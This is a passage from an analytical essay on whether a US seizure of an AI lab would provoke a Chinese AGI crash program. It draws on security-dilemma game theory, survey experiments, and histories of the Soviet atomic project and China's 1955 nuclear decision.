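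Chinese leaders, however, would act on their own judgment of this question, which might differ from Fearon's. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, even when they are technically wrong. Miles Brundage adds that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralize its deterrent.

The second condition looks unfavorable for a seized lab regardless of what AI can do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI with nuclear technology, which needs visible facilities and has a narrow range of uses. Civilian and military AI often work identically, and an inspector would have to see a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry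 recognizable features, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. These features would help Beijing identify an American weapon but reveal little about a seized lab, which could race to AGI without building anything that counted as military.

### Kydd's trust game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd gave the spiral model a mathematical form in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In a simple version of his game, two states each choose to race or show restraint without knowing what the other will do. With illustrative payoffs, a security seeker gets 4 if both show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races.

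Let p be the probability, in China's view, that the United States will show restraint. China's expected payoffs are:

restraint: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as racing for China when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is the chance it gives to American restraint. At 75 percent, China expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. If a seizure lowers its estimate to 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. It would still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, and would still think American restraint more likely than not.

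The earlier illustration of Chinese beliefs gives a similar result. There, a seizure raised Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington was both hostile and convinced of AGI from 18 to about 47 percent. If Beijing expected Washington to race only in that case, its trust in American restraint would fall from 82 to about 53 percent, taking it below the threshold.

Trust can also fall without any change in China's opinion of American motives. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the United States is a security seeker, and a 90 percent chance that a security-seeking United States would trust China enough to hold back. China then puts the chance of American restraint at 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is high enough for China to hold back too. If China takes the seizure as a sign of American fear, it might lower the second estimate to 80 percent. The chance of restraint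 would then be 64 percent, which is too low, and China would race.

A different kind of state would get 5 from racing alone. Its expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Because p cannot exceed 1, this is always greater than 4p, its expected payoff from restraint. Even if this state were certain of American restraint, it would race and get 5 rather than 4. Neither reassurance nor a seizure would change its choice, because it would race anyway.

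Many arguments for racing assume payoffs of this second kind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so someone who thinks these payoffs describe China cannot consistently claim that an American seizure would cause China to race. The paper rejects these payoffs, arguing that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that winning might not bring dominance, and that a country which races makes its opponent more likely to race. The last point holds only if the opponent's choice depends on what it expects the other side to do, as in Kydd's game.

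The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs too. The table below keeps the value of mutual restraint at 4 and changes the rest.

| China's situation | Races alone | Both race | Only the US races | Trust needed for restraint | At 75% trust | At 60% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% | Restraint | Race |
| The loser is dominated for good | 3 | 2 | −4 | 86% | Race | Race |
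| Nuclear weapons protect the loser | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | Restraint | Restraint |
| Any race risks losing control of AI | 2 | 1 | −1 | 50% | Restraint | Restraint |
| China most wants to win | 5 | 2 | 0 | None is enough | Race | Race |

A seizure changes China's choice only in the basic case, where trust starts above the threshold and ends below it. If Chinese leaders thought the loser would be dominated for good, they would already be racing at 75 percent trust. If they agreed with Fearon about nuclear weapons, a drop to 60 percent would not make them race. Fear of losing control of AI also makes restraint easier to sustain, because it lowers the value of every outcome in which somebody races. The *Qiushi* warning about an intelligence explosion would therefore favor restraint if Chinese leaders believed it.

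Yoder and Haynes ran laboratory experiments on the security dilemma, which they attribute to misplaced distrust between states with benign intentions. In the basic case of the game, low initial trust would be hard to overcome even if both governments wanted restraint. If China put the chance of American restraint at 40 percent, it would race, and it would still race if a reassurance raised that estimate to 60 percent.

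### Greedy states and insecure states

Charles Glaser connected the two models to a choice of policy. His 1997 article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) divides rivals into greedy states and insecure ones. If China is greedy, the usual prescription is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and weaken China economically and politically. If China is insecure, the choice is harder because those steps could make it more dangerous.

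A state facing an insecure rival may do better by giving up a capability it could have had. Glaser's Foreign Affairs article cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially banned missile defenses that could have stopped the other side from retaliating. Although defensive, these systems would have made a first strike safer for whoever had them. A government that seized a lab could take a comparable step by forbidding work there on tools for tracking Chinese submarines or disabling Chinese nuclear command systems. Outsiders would struggle to verify the ban because much of that work would take place on ordinary computers.

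A state can also be greedy about some things and insecure about others. Chinese leaders might want control of Taiwan whatever Washington did, but want AGI only because they feared an American monopoly. In Kydd's terms, China would then have a security seeker's payoffs in an AI race but not in the dispute over Taiwan, so reassurance about the lab could be useful even though reassurance about Taiwan was not.

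### What happens when people imagine the other side's view

If spirals come from misunderstanding, people should become less hostile when they think about how their own country looks to the other side. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using a survey experiment with members of the public in China and the United States. They measured how taking the other country's perspective changed the policies respondents preferred.

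Kertzer and his colleagues found thinking consistent with the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed respondents' policy preferences, but it often led them to favor escalation instead of cooperation. The effect depended on what they already believed. When people convinced that the United States is hostile imagine being an American official, they may simply imagine a hostile plan in more detail. If Chinese leaders reason this way, an American appeal to see the seizure from Washington's side could backfire.

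In a monograph for American national security staff, Abbe (2026) similarly argues that perspective taking is necessary but introduces biases of its own. American observers tend to project their own outlook onto others, while Chinese observers tend to see others as adversaries. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint, reanalyzed data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and found instead that perspective taking reduced support for escalation, though nationalism consistently increased it. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, so it raises some doubt about the backfire effect but does not refute it.

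In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tried other ways of reducing the fear. They surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted some respondents to consider factors that theorists expect to calm a rival, including the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons and each side's fear of the other. None of these prompts appeared to make people feel much less threatened. The finding suggests that telling Chinese citizens that a seizure is defensive would achieve little. It does not disprove Jervis's 1978 argument, because a survey prompt is much weaker than a real change in a rival's forces.

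Ordinary citizens would not decide how China responds, but their answers may suggest how leaders think. Kertzer combined 162 paired comparisons from experiments on political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two. Leaders have intelligence reports and advisers that survey respondents lack. But in other experiments Kertzer ran with Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals, so a committee would not necessarily correct a leader's mistake.

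### The argument that only capabilities matter

Some theorists think that governments should and do ignore rivals' motives. Structural realists explain what states do by the lack of a higher authority that could protect them. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues from this premise that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete as a result. He rejects the offense-defense reasoning that Jervis used to identify milder cases. If he is right, Beijing would respond to what a seized lab could do, and Washington's reason for seizing it would hardly matter.

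A government has good reasons to distrust what it learns about a rival's motives. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a split among realists over whether a state can reveal its intentions. Defensive realists think it can do so through the kind of forces it builds, while offensive realists think this is hopeless because an aggressor would gain by looking peaceful. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* adds that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it wants only security. An honest government may therefore find costly signals, acts that would hurt a deceiver more than an honest sender, too dangerous to send.

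Capabilities alone cannot explain whom states fear, since American officials worry more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's larger arsenal. A structural realist could answer that great powers such as the United States and China already expect the worst of each other, so changes in capability explain most of the changes in their behavior. Beijing's push to match Mythos fits this argument because a private company's new model was enough to cause it.

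Under the capabilities view, China could still respond differently to different seizures. A lab that stopped training would be less capable in a year than one that had received most of the country's AI chips. But Chinese planners would also count what the stopped lab could do if it restarted, so guarded weights and idle chips would not reassure them much.

### Which model fits China

Recent work applying the security dilemma to superintelligence mostly supports the spiral model for China. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They quote Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if that story takes hold, so American talk of a race could start one, much as American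 weapons would in Jervis's original model.

A supporter of the deterrence model could reply that China is short of chips, so its failure to race is weak evidence of what it wants. In Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Van Jackson is not sure that either government has defensive intentions, and he points to Xi's nationalism and the Chinese military's response to Xi's priorities. He still takes feedback loops seriously as a possible cause of war. Two ambitious states can provoke each other even if neither would be satisfied with mutual restraint.

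The two models make different predictions about several things that outsiders could in principle observe.

| Evidence | Would favor the spiral model | Would favor the deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Chinese state AGI efforts grow soon after American moves | The efforts grow on a schedule of their own |
| American restraint | China slows down or offers limits in return | China uses the time to catch up or pull ahead |
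| American pressure | China diverts more resources to AGI | China drops projects or accepts terms it had refused |
| Offer of verified limits | China accepts even when it is close to the lead | China refuses, or accepts and cheats |
| Internal records | Leaders discuss fear of American dominance | Leaders discuss opportunities to dominate |

Changes in American policy offer a rough test of the two models. Washington tightened its chip controls for several years, then loosened some of them and let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China is a security seeker, the looser rules should make a state crash program less attractive. If it is greedy, its leaders should take them as a sign of weakness and use the chips to press ahead. Chinese companies would buy more chips in either case to serve their customers, so higher sales wouldn't show which model is right. A state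 order moving those chips from commercial products to an AGI project would be more informative, especially if it came while American pressure was falling.

A response to one seizure would be harder to interpret, because nobody could see what China would have done otherwise. The chance that the seizure causes a race is the chance that China is a security seeker whose trust is still above the threshold, multiplied by the chance that the seizure would then push its trust below the threshold. If both chances were 50 percent, the seizure would have a 25 percent chance of causing a race. Otherwise, China would race anyway or hold back despite the seizure.

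## The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima

Supporters of a state AGI program often compare it to the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet response to that project is a natural test of the claim that a seizure would set off a rival crash program. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. But Stalin launched his crash program only after the United States bombed Hiroshima, as the historian David Holloway showed in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). By then Soviet spies had been reporting on Western bomb work for almost four years.

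Chinese leaders might react to a seizure as Stalin reacted to the Manhattan Project, by watching it and starting a small program of their own. Or they might react as he did to Hiroshima, when he made the Soviet bomb project a top priority.

### What Moscow knew by 1942

Soviet physicists realized without help from spies that a bomb might be possible. German chemists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission, and physicists in several countries then asked whether one split could trigger others in a chain reaction. *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018) describes an unpublished Soviet paper, written before the German invasion, that estimated an explosion would need 10 kilograms of uranium. In February 1941, Maslov urged the military to organize work on atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Germany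 invaded that June, and most Soviet nuclear research stopped as physicists moved to more pressing war work.

In July 1941 the MAUD committee of British physicists reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. They thought Britain could produce the uranium within a few years. Winston Churchill approved a bomb project based on the report, and Franklin Roosevelt ordered further work after hearing its findings. A Soviet agent in London confirmed in September that Britain had decided to build the weapon, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), and the MAUD report itself reached Moscow in October, but nobody there acted on it.

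Holloway gives two reasons for the Soviet delay. The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that was years away could wait. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material from his British agents seemed too good.

Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, tried to get the research restarted. According to the Nuclear Museum, he sent pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb to Igor Kurchatov, a leading nuclear physicist, but got no response. Flerov also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear research program.

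Without help from spies, Flerov had worked out from a gap in the scientific literature that a secret program existed. But Rudolf Peierls, a physicist whose calculations had led to the MAUD report, was not sure Flerov's letter alone would have changed anything. In his 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that Stalin also had the British material and intelligence about a German project. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans, in early 1942. If so, Beria thought the reports important enough to pass on even though he distrusted them.

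### The small program of 1942 to 1945

Stalin signed the first order for uranium research on September 28, 1942. The title of the Wilson Center's translation, *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), misnames the Soviet State Defense Committee, the small group that ran the country during the war. The order gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. It also required the academy to set up a nuclear laboratory and separate enough uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, for experiments. It required a factory in Kazan to build a single laboratory centrifuge.

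A second order, dated February 11, 1943, established the laboratory that became Laboratory No. 2, with Kurchatov in charge. He had already read the MAUD report in Russian translation and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He was not allowed to tell his colleagues about the stolen reports, so he proposed promising lines of research at seminars and let them work out the details.

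The Soviet atomic program progressed slowly during the war. Peierls lists shortages of particle accelerators, uranium and heavy water, which some reactor designs need. Recruiting was hard because every other war program competed for the same people. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) puts the wartime effort at about twenty physicists and a small staff.

In September 1944, Kurchatov told Beria that foreign governments had concentrated scientists and engineers on a scale never seen before (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). He called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory" and asked for an effort worthy of a great state. Beria took over the project from the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at the end of that year, and work sped up somewhat.

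Soviet intelligence was also improving. By early 1945 it had "a clear general picture of the Manhattan project," as Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944, explained how to detonate a bomb by implosion, using conventional explosives to compress the nuclear material. In June 1945 he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also reported that the Americans planned to test it on July 10 and, if it worked, to use it against Japan.

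In May 1945, Germany had just surrendered, and the Soviet government knew what the Americans were building and roughly when they would test it. Even so, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin, Beria and Molotov still felt no urgency.

### Potsdam, Hiroshima and the decree of August 20

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. Later that month, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman recalled that Stalin showed no special interest. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stalin privately told his advisers that the Americans wanted to demand more in negotiations, and that Kurchatov had to hurry.

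If that account is right, Stalin had begun to react before Hiroshima. Peierls doubted that Stalin understood what Truman had told him, and said that one Russian historian who claimed to have overheard an order to speed up the work had written a book full of serious errors. Any such order would have come only weeks before Hiroshima, and the large transfer of resources came after the bombing.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and Nagasaki three days later. On August 20 Stalin signed the decree that created the Soviet crash program. The decree, available in translation as the Wilson Center's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), put all atomic work under a Special Committee of nine, with Beria as chairman and Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa as its two scientists. A new First Main Directorate would run the laboratories, mines and factories.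 Its director, Boris Vannikov, gave up his post as munitions minister to lead it.

The decree gave the atomic project unusual freedom from the rest of the Soviet state. The Special Committee would decide how much money, labor and material the directorate needed, and the state planning agency would put those amounts in a special budget category. No other organization could interfere in the work or even ask about it without permission from the State Defense Committee. The Special Committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories to transfer to the project.

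Stalin combined espionage with a program to build a bomb. The decree's last point made Beria responsible for organizing foreign intelligence work to learn more about atomic bombs and the uranium industry. A rival could likewise steal from a seized lab while trying to match it.

### The size of the crash program

Kurchatov met Stalin for about an hour on January 25, 1946. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946) records that Stalin saw no point in small-scale work and wanted the project carried out "on a Russian scale." The scientists were not to look for the cheapest methods and were to make full use of German people, equipment and factories. Stalin also promised several thousand people an excellent standard of living, with cars and country houses. According to one line of the translated notes, the work need not proceed quickly and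 in crude forms, which may have been a warning against poor shortcuts.

The Soviet government set very short deadlines in 1946. In April it created Design Bureau No. 11, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, in the town of Sarov, which then disappeared from Soviet maps. *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, by Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, reproduces the order of June 21, 1946, which required a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by January 1, 1948, a deadline the bureau missed by about 20 months. The bureau could put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates. Its workers received high wages and larger food rations while the whole country was under rationing.

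The change in staff is very large, though the available figures count different groups. The physicist figure and the CIA estimate come from the Nuclear Museum and Carnegie Quarterly, and the others come from Holloway's interview.

| Date | People | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | About 20 | Physicists only |
| Early 1945 | About 1,000 or fewer | Everyone involved |
| May 1945 | 400 more requested | Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff |
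| 1950 | Up to 460,000 | CIA estimate |
| 1951 | More than 600,000 | Official Soviet total, including miners and builders |

Most of the people in the 1951 total worked in uranium mining, prospecting or construction rather than science. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 mined or searched for it in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction. Prisoners did much of the mining and building. The remaining 100,000 or so worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium center and similar sites. That was still roughly a hundred times the size of the entire project in early 1945. The project would have grown to some extent once Kurchatov's team moved from experiments to production, whatever the Americans did, but the plans of May 1945 did not yet include that move.

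The Soviet Union took on this program after losing 26 or 27 million people in the war. Officials called the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal documents. An experimental reactor started up in December 1946 and a plutonium-producing reactor in June 1948. The first bomb exploded near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, about four years after the August decree. Peierls reckoned that the Americans had taken about as long to get from the start of the Manhattan Project to their first test.

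The test came much sooner than American officials had expected. According to Peierls, many Western soldiers and politicians thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb for many years, although scientists who had met their Soviet colleagues often knew better. In the foreword to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), the economist Raymond Franck writes that early American plans for containing the Soviet Union assumed it was about a decade from a usable bomb, and that the test came at least five years too early for Western comfort. A government that seized an AI lab to protect a lead could likewise underestimate China if it judged China's future effort by its effort before the seizure.

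### Why the effort stayed small until August 1945

The simplest reading of this history is that years of knowledge about the American program led Stalin to start a small effort, and the use of a working bomb led to a crash program. Several other explanations are possible, and some hold for part of the period.

Wartime scarcity explains much of the delay between 1941 and 1944. In October 1941 the government was in danger of losing Moscow, and when Kurchatov began recruiting a year later, the Battle of Stalingrad was under way. Scarcity is a less convincing explanation for the summer of 1945. The Soviet Union had started to demobilize in May and June, yet Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 people. The country was still devastated when Stalin signed the August decree, but he found the resources anyway. However, the three months between Germany's defeat and Hiroshima are a short period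 to judge by, and the government might have planned something larger a year later, as it recovered from the war, even without Hiroshima.

Distrust of the intelligence also mattered, which is consistent with the simple reading. One intelligence officer wrote that Beria suspected from the start that the enemy was using disinformation to trick the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work that had no future. A spy's report is weak evidence for someone with that suspicion, because he would expect the same report if the bomb were a hoax.

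Bayes' rule shows how weak this evidence was. To use invented numbers, suppose Beria thought there was a 20 percent chance that a bomb could work. If he considered an agent's report on the bomb 90 percent likely if it could work and 60 percent likely if it could not, the likelihood ratio was 1.5, and the report would raise his estimate only to about 27 percent. Further reports from the same agents would add less than their number suggests, since one deception could have produced all of them. Hiroshima was much stronger evidence because nobody could have faked it, and the chance of seeing a city destroyed by an atomic bomb was practically zero if such a bomb could not work.

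Kurchatov found the reports convincing when he read them in 1942. He could judge the physics himself, but he lacked the authority to order factories to produce graphite. Some people in the Soviet state therefore knew about the bomb long before August 1945, while the men who controlled the state's budget remained unconvinced or uninterested. Similarly, a Chinese AI specialist could understand a seized lab's work while the leaders he reported to were not persuaded by it or not interested.

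In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium for the project. It had a few undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and access to an old mine in Czechoslovakia, and only in 1946 did it discover very large deposits in the mountains of southeastern Germany. The shortage was partly due to the earlier lack of interest, because nobody had searched seriously. Stalin ordered the crash program before the German discovery, so the shortage did not determine when he acted, but it did slow the work. A Soviet team in Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide in May 1945 and sent it home, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first reactor.

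The change in relations with the United States is harder to separate from the effect of Hiroshima. Until 1945 the Americans were allies building the bomb to use against countries the Soviet Union also regarded as enemies. As the war ended, the United States could use the bomb to put diplomatic pressure on Moscow. Peierls quotes Holloway's judgment that Stalin expected no war in the near future and saw the immediate danger as "the threat of atomic diplomacy." The size of the American arsenal supports this judgment, since Fuchs helped Moscow learn that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly before Washington could use it to shape the postwar settlement.

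Hiroshima showed Stalin that the bomb worked and that the Americans would use it, just as their alliance with him was losing its purpose. Historians cannot say how large the Soviet program would have become if he had learned only that the bomb worked. There is firmer evidence that before August 1945, neither the existence of a vast American state program nor detailed knowledge of its design had been enough to produce a Soviet crash program.

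*Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how secret reports from abroad overturned the assumption that an atomic bomb was a distant prospect and made the Kremlin take more interest in its physicists. The small program that followed gave the later crash program a head start. Kurchatov had been working on an experimental reactor since 1943, and it was running 16 months after the August 1945 decree that launched the crash program. A rival that responds to a seizure with a modest research effort may therefore be preparing to expand quickly, even if its budget suggests indifference.

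### What espionage saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union range from several months to a few years. The Nuclear Museum puts it at six months to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book says the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb without Western intelligence by 1951 or 1952, 16 to 40 months after the actual test. The two ranges overlap at about a year and a half to two years.

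Stolen designs let Soviet engineers work on several stages at once. The project's leaders decided in 1946 to copy the American bombs as closely as they could, and Goncharov and colleagues credit the intelligence with making the short deadlines possible. But Khariton, who directed the bomb's design, had his team verify everything themselves because Fuchs might have been wrong or deceiving them. Much of the project's time went to mining uranium, producing pure graphite and building reactors, and the stolen designs could do little to shorten that work.

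The Soviet physicists also learned a great deal from public sources. After Hiroshima they knew that a bomb was possible, and the Smyth Report, an official American account of the project, helped them choose between methods. An estimate of what spying saved has to leave out what they would have learned this way. Historians may still revise the figure. TASS (2025) reported in October that Russia's foreign intelligence service had released more secret papers from the atomic project, including a 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on ways to enrich uranium.

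Soviet physicists developed the hydrogen bomb with much less help from espionage. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas, but these were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet scientists tested a thermonuclear device of their own design in August 1953 and a more powerful one, similar in concept to the American design, in 1955. Espionage sped up the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the country had the scientists to build one without it.

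### Whether reassurance could have prevented the Soviet bomb

Under the spiral model, Stalin built the bomb because he was afraid, and better American behavior might have changed his mind. Some of the record supports this. Holloway found no plans for an unprovoked Soviet invasion of Western Europe in the documents he saw, and thinks the atomic program was meant for defense against an attack from the West. Both governments made matters worse by trying to look firm. Soviet negotiators took a hard line to show that the American monopoly did not intimidate them, and Western governments saw this as proof of Soviet aggression. American anxiety rose when the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, even though the Soviets did not yet have a significant arsenal.

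But Holloway also thinks Stalin would probably not have accepted international control of atomic weapons if the Americans had told him about the bomb before using it. Even if Truman had never tried to gain anything from the bomb, Stalin would have counted its existence in the balance of power. He saw the American monopoly as a greater danger than the weapon itself, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious remedy. He suspected that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, was a way to make the monopoly permanent.

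If Holloway is right, a clear explanation of American motives could have made relations less hostile without stopping the Soviet program. China might likewise accept that Washington seized a lab for safety and still refuse to let the United States alone have what the lab contained.

### How far the case applies to a seized lab

If the American government took over a lab and classified its research, the lab's papers, product releases and conference talks would stop or become much rarer. Chinese researchers would notice, as Flerov did. But Flerov could infer from the missing papers only that a secret project existed, not how close it was to success, and his colleagues and the officials he approached were not persuaded. An abrupt silence from a seized lab might likewise alarm Chinese engineers well before anyone who could give them more chips.

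Unlike the Manhattan Project, the seizure would probably be public, so Chinese leaders would not need to wonder whether their spies had invented it. They could still doubt that the lab was about to produce anything decisive. Beria feared that the enemy wanted him to waste money, and Di Dongsheng's view of the American pursuit of AGI as a costly faith is a modern equivalent.

The biggest weakness of the Soviet comparison is that Chinese leaders have far more direct evidence of what AI can do than Stalin had of the bomb in 1944. The first atomic bomb was tested in July 1945, and two more destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. AI is already public and in use around the world. Chinese engineers can study American models and test their own against them, and Beijing has already pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos. Chinese leaders might therefore believe warnings about the next model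 more readily than Beria believed the MAUD report, and respond to a seizure sooner than the Soviet case suggests.

Gradual progress in AI could also make Chinese leaders slower to respond. A nuclear explosion shows that a bomb works, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so AI could keep improving without any single event forcing a decision. China also has no alliance with the United States to lose, so a seizure would not change their relationship as sharply as the end of the war changed US-Soviet relations in 1945.

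The closest parallel to seizing an AI lab is the start of the Manhattan Project, when the American government took charge of a promising technology and kept the work secret. Stalin responded with a feasibility study and a small laboratory. How Washington used the lab afterwards could matter more. If American officials used a seized model to shut down another country's air defenses or power grid, Chinese leaders would know what the model could do and that Washington was willing to use it.

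## China's 1955 nuclear decision and the Two Bombs, One Satellite program

The Chinese Communist Party has had to decide once before whether to match a weapon that the United States built first. On January 15, 1955, Mao Zedong and other party leaders approved a nuclear weapons program, code-named 02. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a full hydrogen bomb in June 1967, then launched a satellite in April 1970. Chinese writers call the effort Two Bombs, One Satellite. The "two bombs" are nuclear weapons and missiles, because the Chinese word *dan* covers both. Beijing now holds up the effort as a model for work on AI and chips.

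Stalin ordered his crash program two weeks after Hiroshima. Mao decided to build a bomb more than nine years after Hiroshima and more than five years after he took power, so the existence of the American bomb alone cannot explain his timing.

### The meeting of January 15, 1955

Mao heard reports that day from the minister of geology, his deputy and Qian Sanqiang, a nuclear physicist who ran the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. Prospectors had recently found uranium in China, and the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Celebrates 50 Years of Nuclear Achievements* describes Mao's excitement at seeing a sample. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, Mao said China's leaders had been too busy to attend to nuclear weapons but would have to do so sooner or later. He said that with Soviet help they must succeed, and that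 they could succeed alone if necessary.

Few of these leaders understood what they were committing to. On January 31, Premier Zhou Enlai told the State Council, China's cabinet, that he and his colleagues had at first recognized only the terms in the documents. He asked Yang Xiufeng, the minister in charge of higher education, whether he understood atomic energy. Yang said he did not, and Zhou told him to audit some courses.

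In the same speech, Zhou described plans for a national signature campaign against atomic weapons, in which villagers could vote by a show of hands. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* notes that China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while pursuing its own bomb. A foreign government that relied on Beijing's public position would have badly misjudged China's plans.

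In *China's Bomb*, Li (2026) disputes that the program began at this meeting. The thesis traces it to 1945, when the Nationalist government started training specialists and exploring for uranium, and argues that the Communists took over and reorganized what they inherited. On that account, the leaders in January 1955 were activating a program already half built, and a smaller shock would have been enough to prompt that than to make them start from nothing.

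### The triggers and their dates

Many accounts explain the decision by American nuclear threats. The dates support some versions of that explanation and rule out others.

| Date | Event | Distance from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to July 1953 | American nuclear threats during the Korean War | About 18 months before, or longer |
| September 3, 1954 | China shells the island of Jinmen, and the Taiwan Strait crisis escalates | About 4 months before |
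| October 1954 | Mao asks the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for nuclear help | About 3 months before |
| December 2, 1954 | The United States and Taiwan sign a defense treaty | About 6 weeks before |
| January 17, 1955 | Moscow publicly offers help with peaceful atomic energy | 2 days after |
| January 29, 1955 | Congress authorizes the use of force to defend Taiwan | 2 weeks after |
| March 1955 | American leaders speak openly of using atomic weapons against China | About 2 months after |

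The Korean War threats gave Chinese leaders a reason to want a bomb, but the war had been over for a year and a half when they decided to build one in 1955. During the war they had reason to wait, because the fighting took money and attention that a nuclear program would have needed.

The Taiwan crisis fits the timing better. Nationalist troops from Taiwan held Jinmen, an island just off the Chinese coast. Shen and Xia write that the United States backed the Nationalists and threatened China with nuclear attack. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* calls that threat critical in convincing Mao that China could not be secure without nuclear weapons. The Mutual Defense Treaty then committed the United States to Taiwan's defense. President Eisenhower sent it to the Senate on January 6, according to the U.S. Senate's *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1955), nine days before Mao's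 meeting.

The bluntest American threats came too late to have caused the decision. Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* describes Secretary of State John Foster Dulles as becoming "positively warlike" at a conference in Bangkok in late February. On March 16 Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. Such remarks may have strengthened Mao's commitment, but he had made it two months earlier.

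Misdated evidence can make the link between American threats and China's decision look stronger than it was. The Nuclear Museum says Mao authorized the project largely in response to the American nuclear threat, and quotes him saying that a nation that does not want to be intimidated has to have the bomb. The quotation closely matches a speech he gave to the Politburo on April 25, 1956. If it comes from that speech, it shows how he justified the program 15 months after approving it. Zhou's speech of January 31, 1955, in which he said the United States had tried and failed to scare China with the threat of war over Taiwan, is closer to the decision.

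Chinese interest in the bomb began before the Taiwan crisis. In 1946 Mao called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger," but the head of the party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists, especially rocket and nuclear specialists. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet test. According to Shen and Xia, Stalin wanted Mao to see that Soviet weapons could protect China, but Mao came away more determined that China should have its own.

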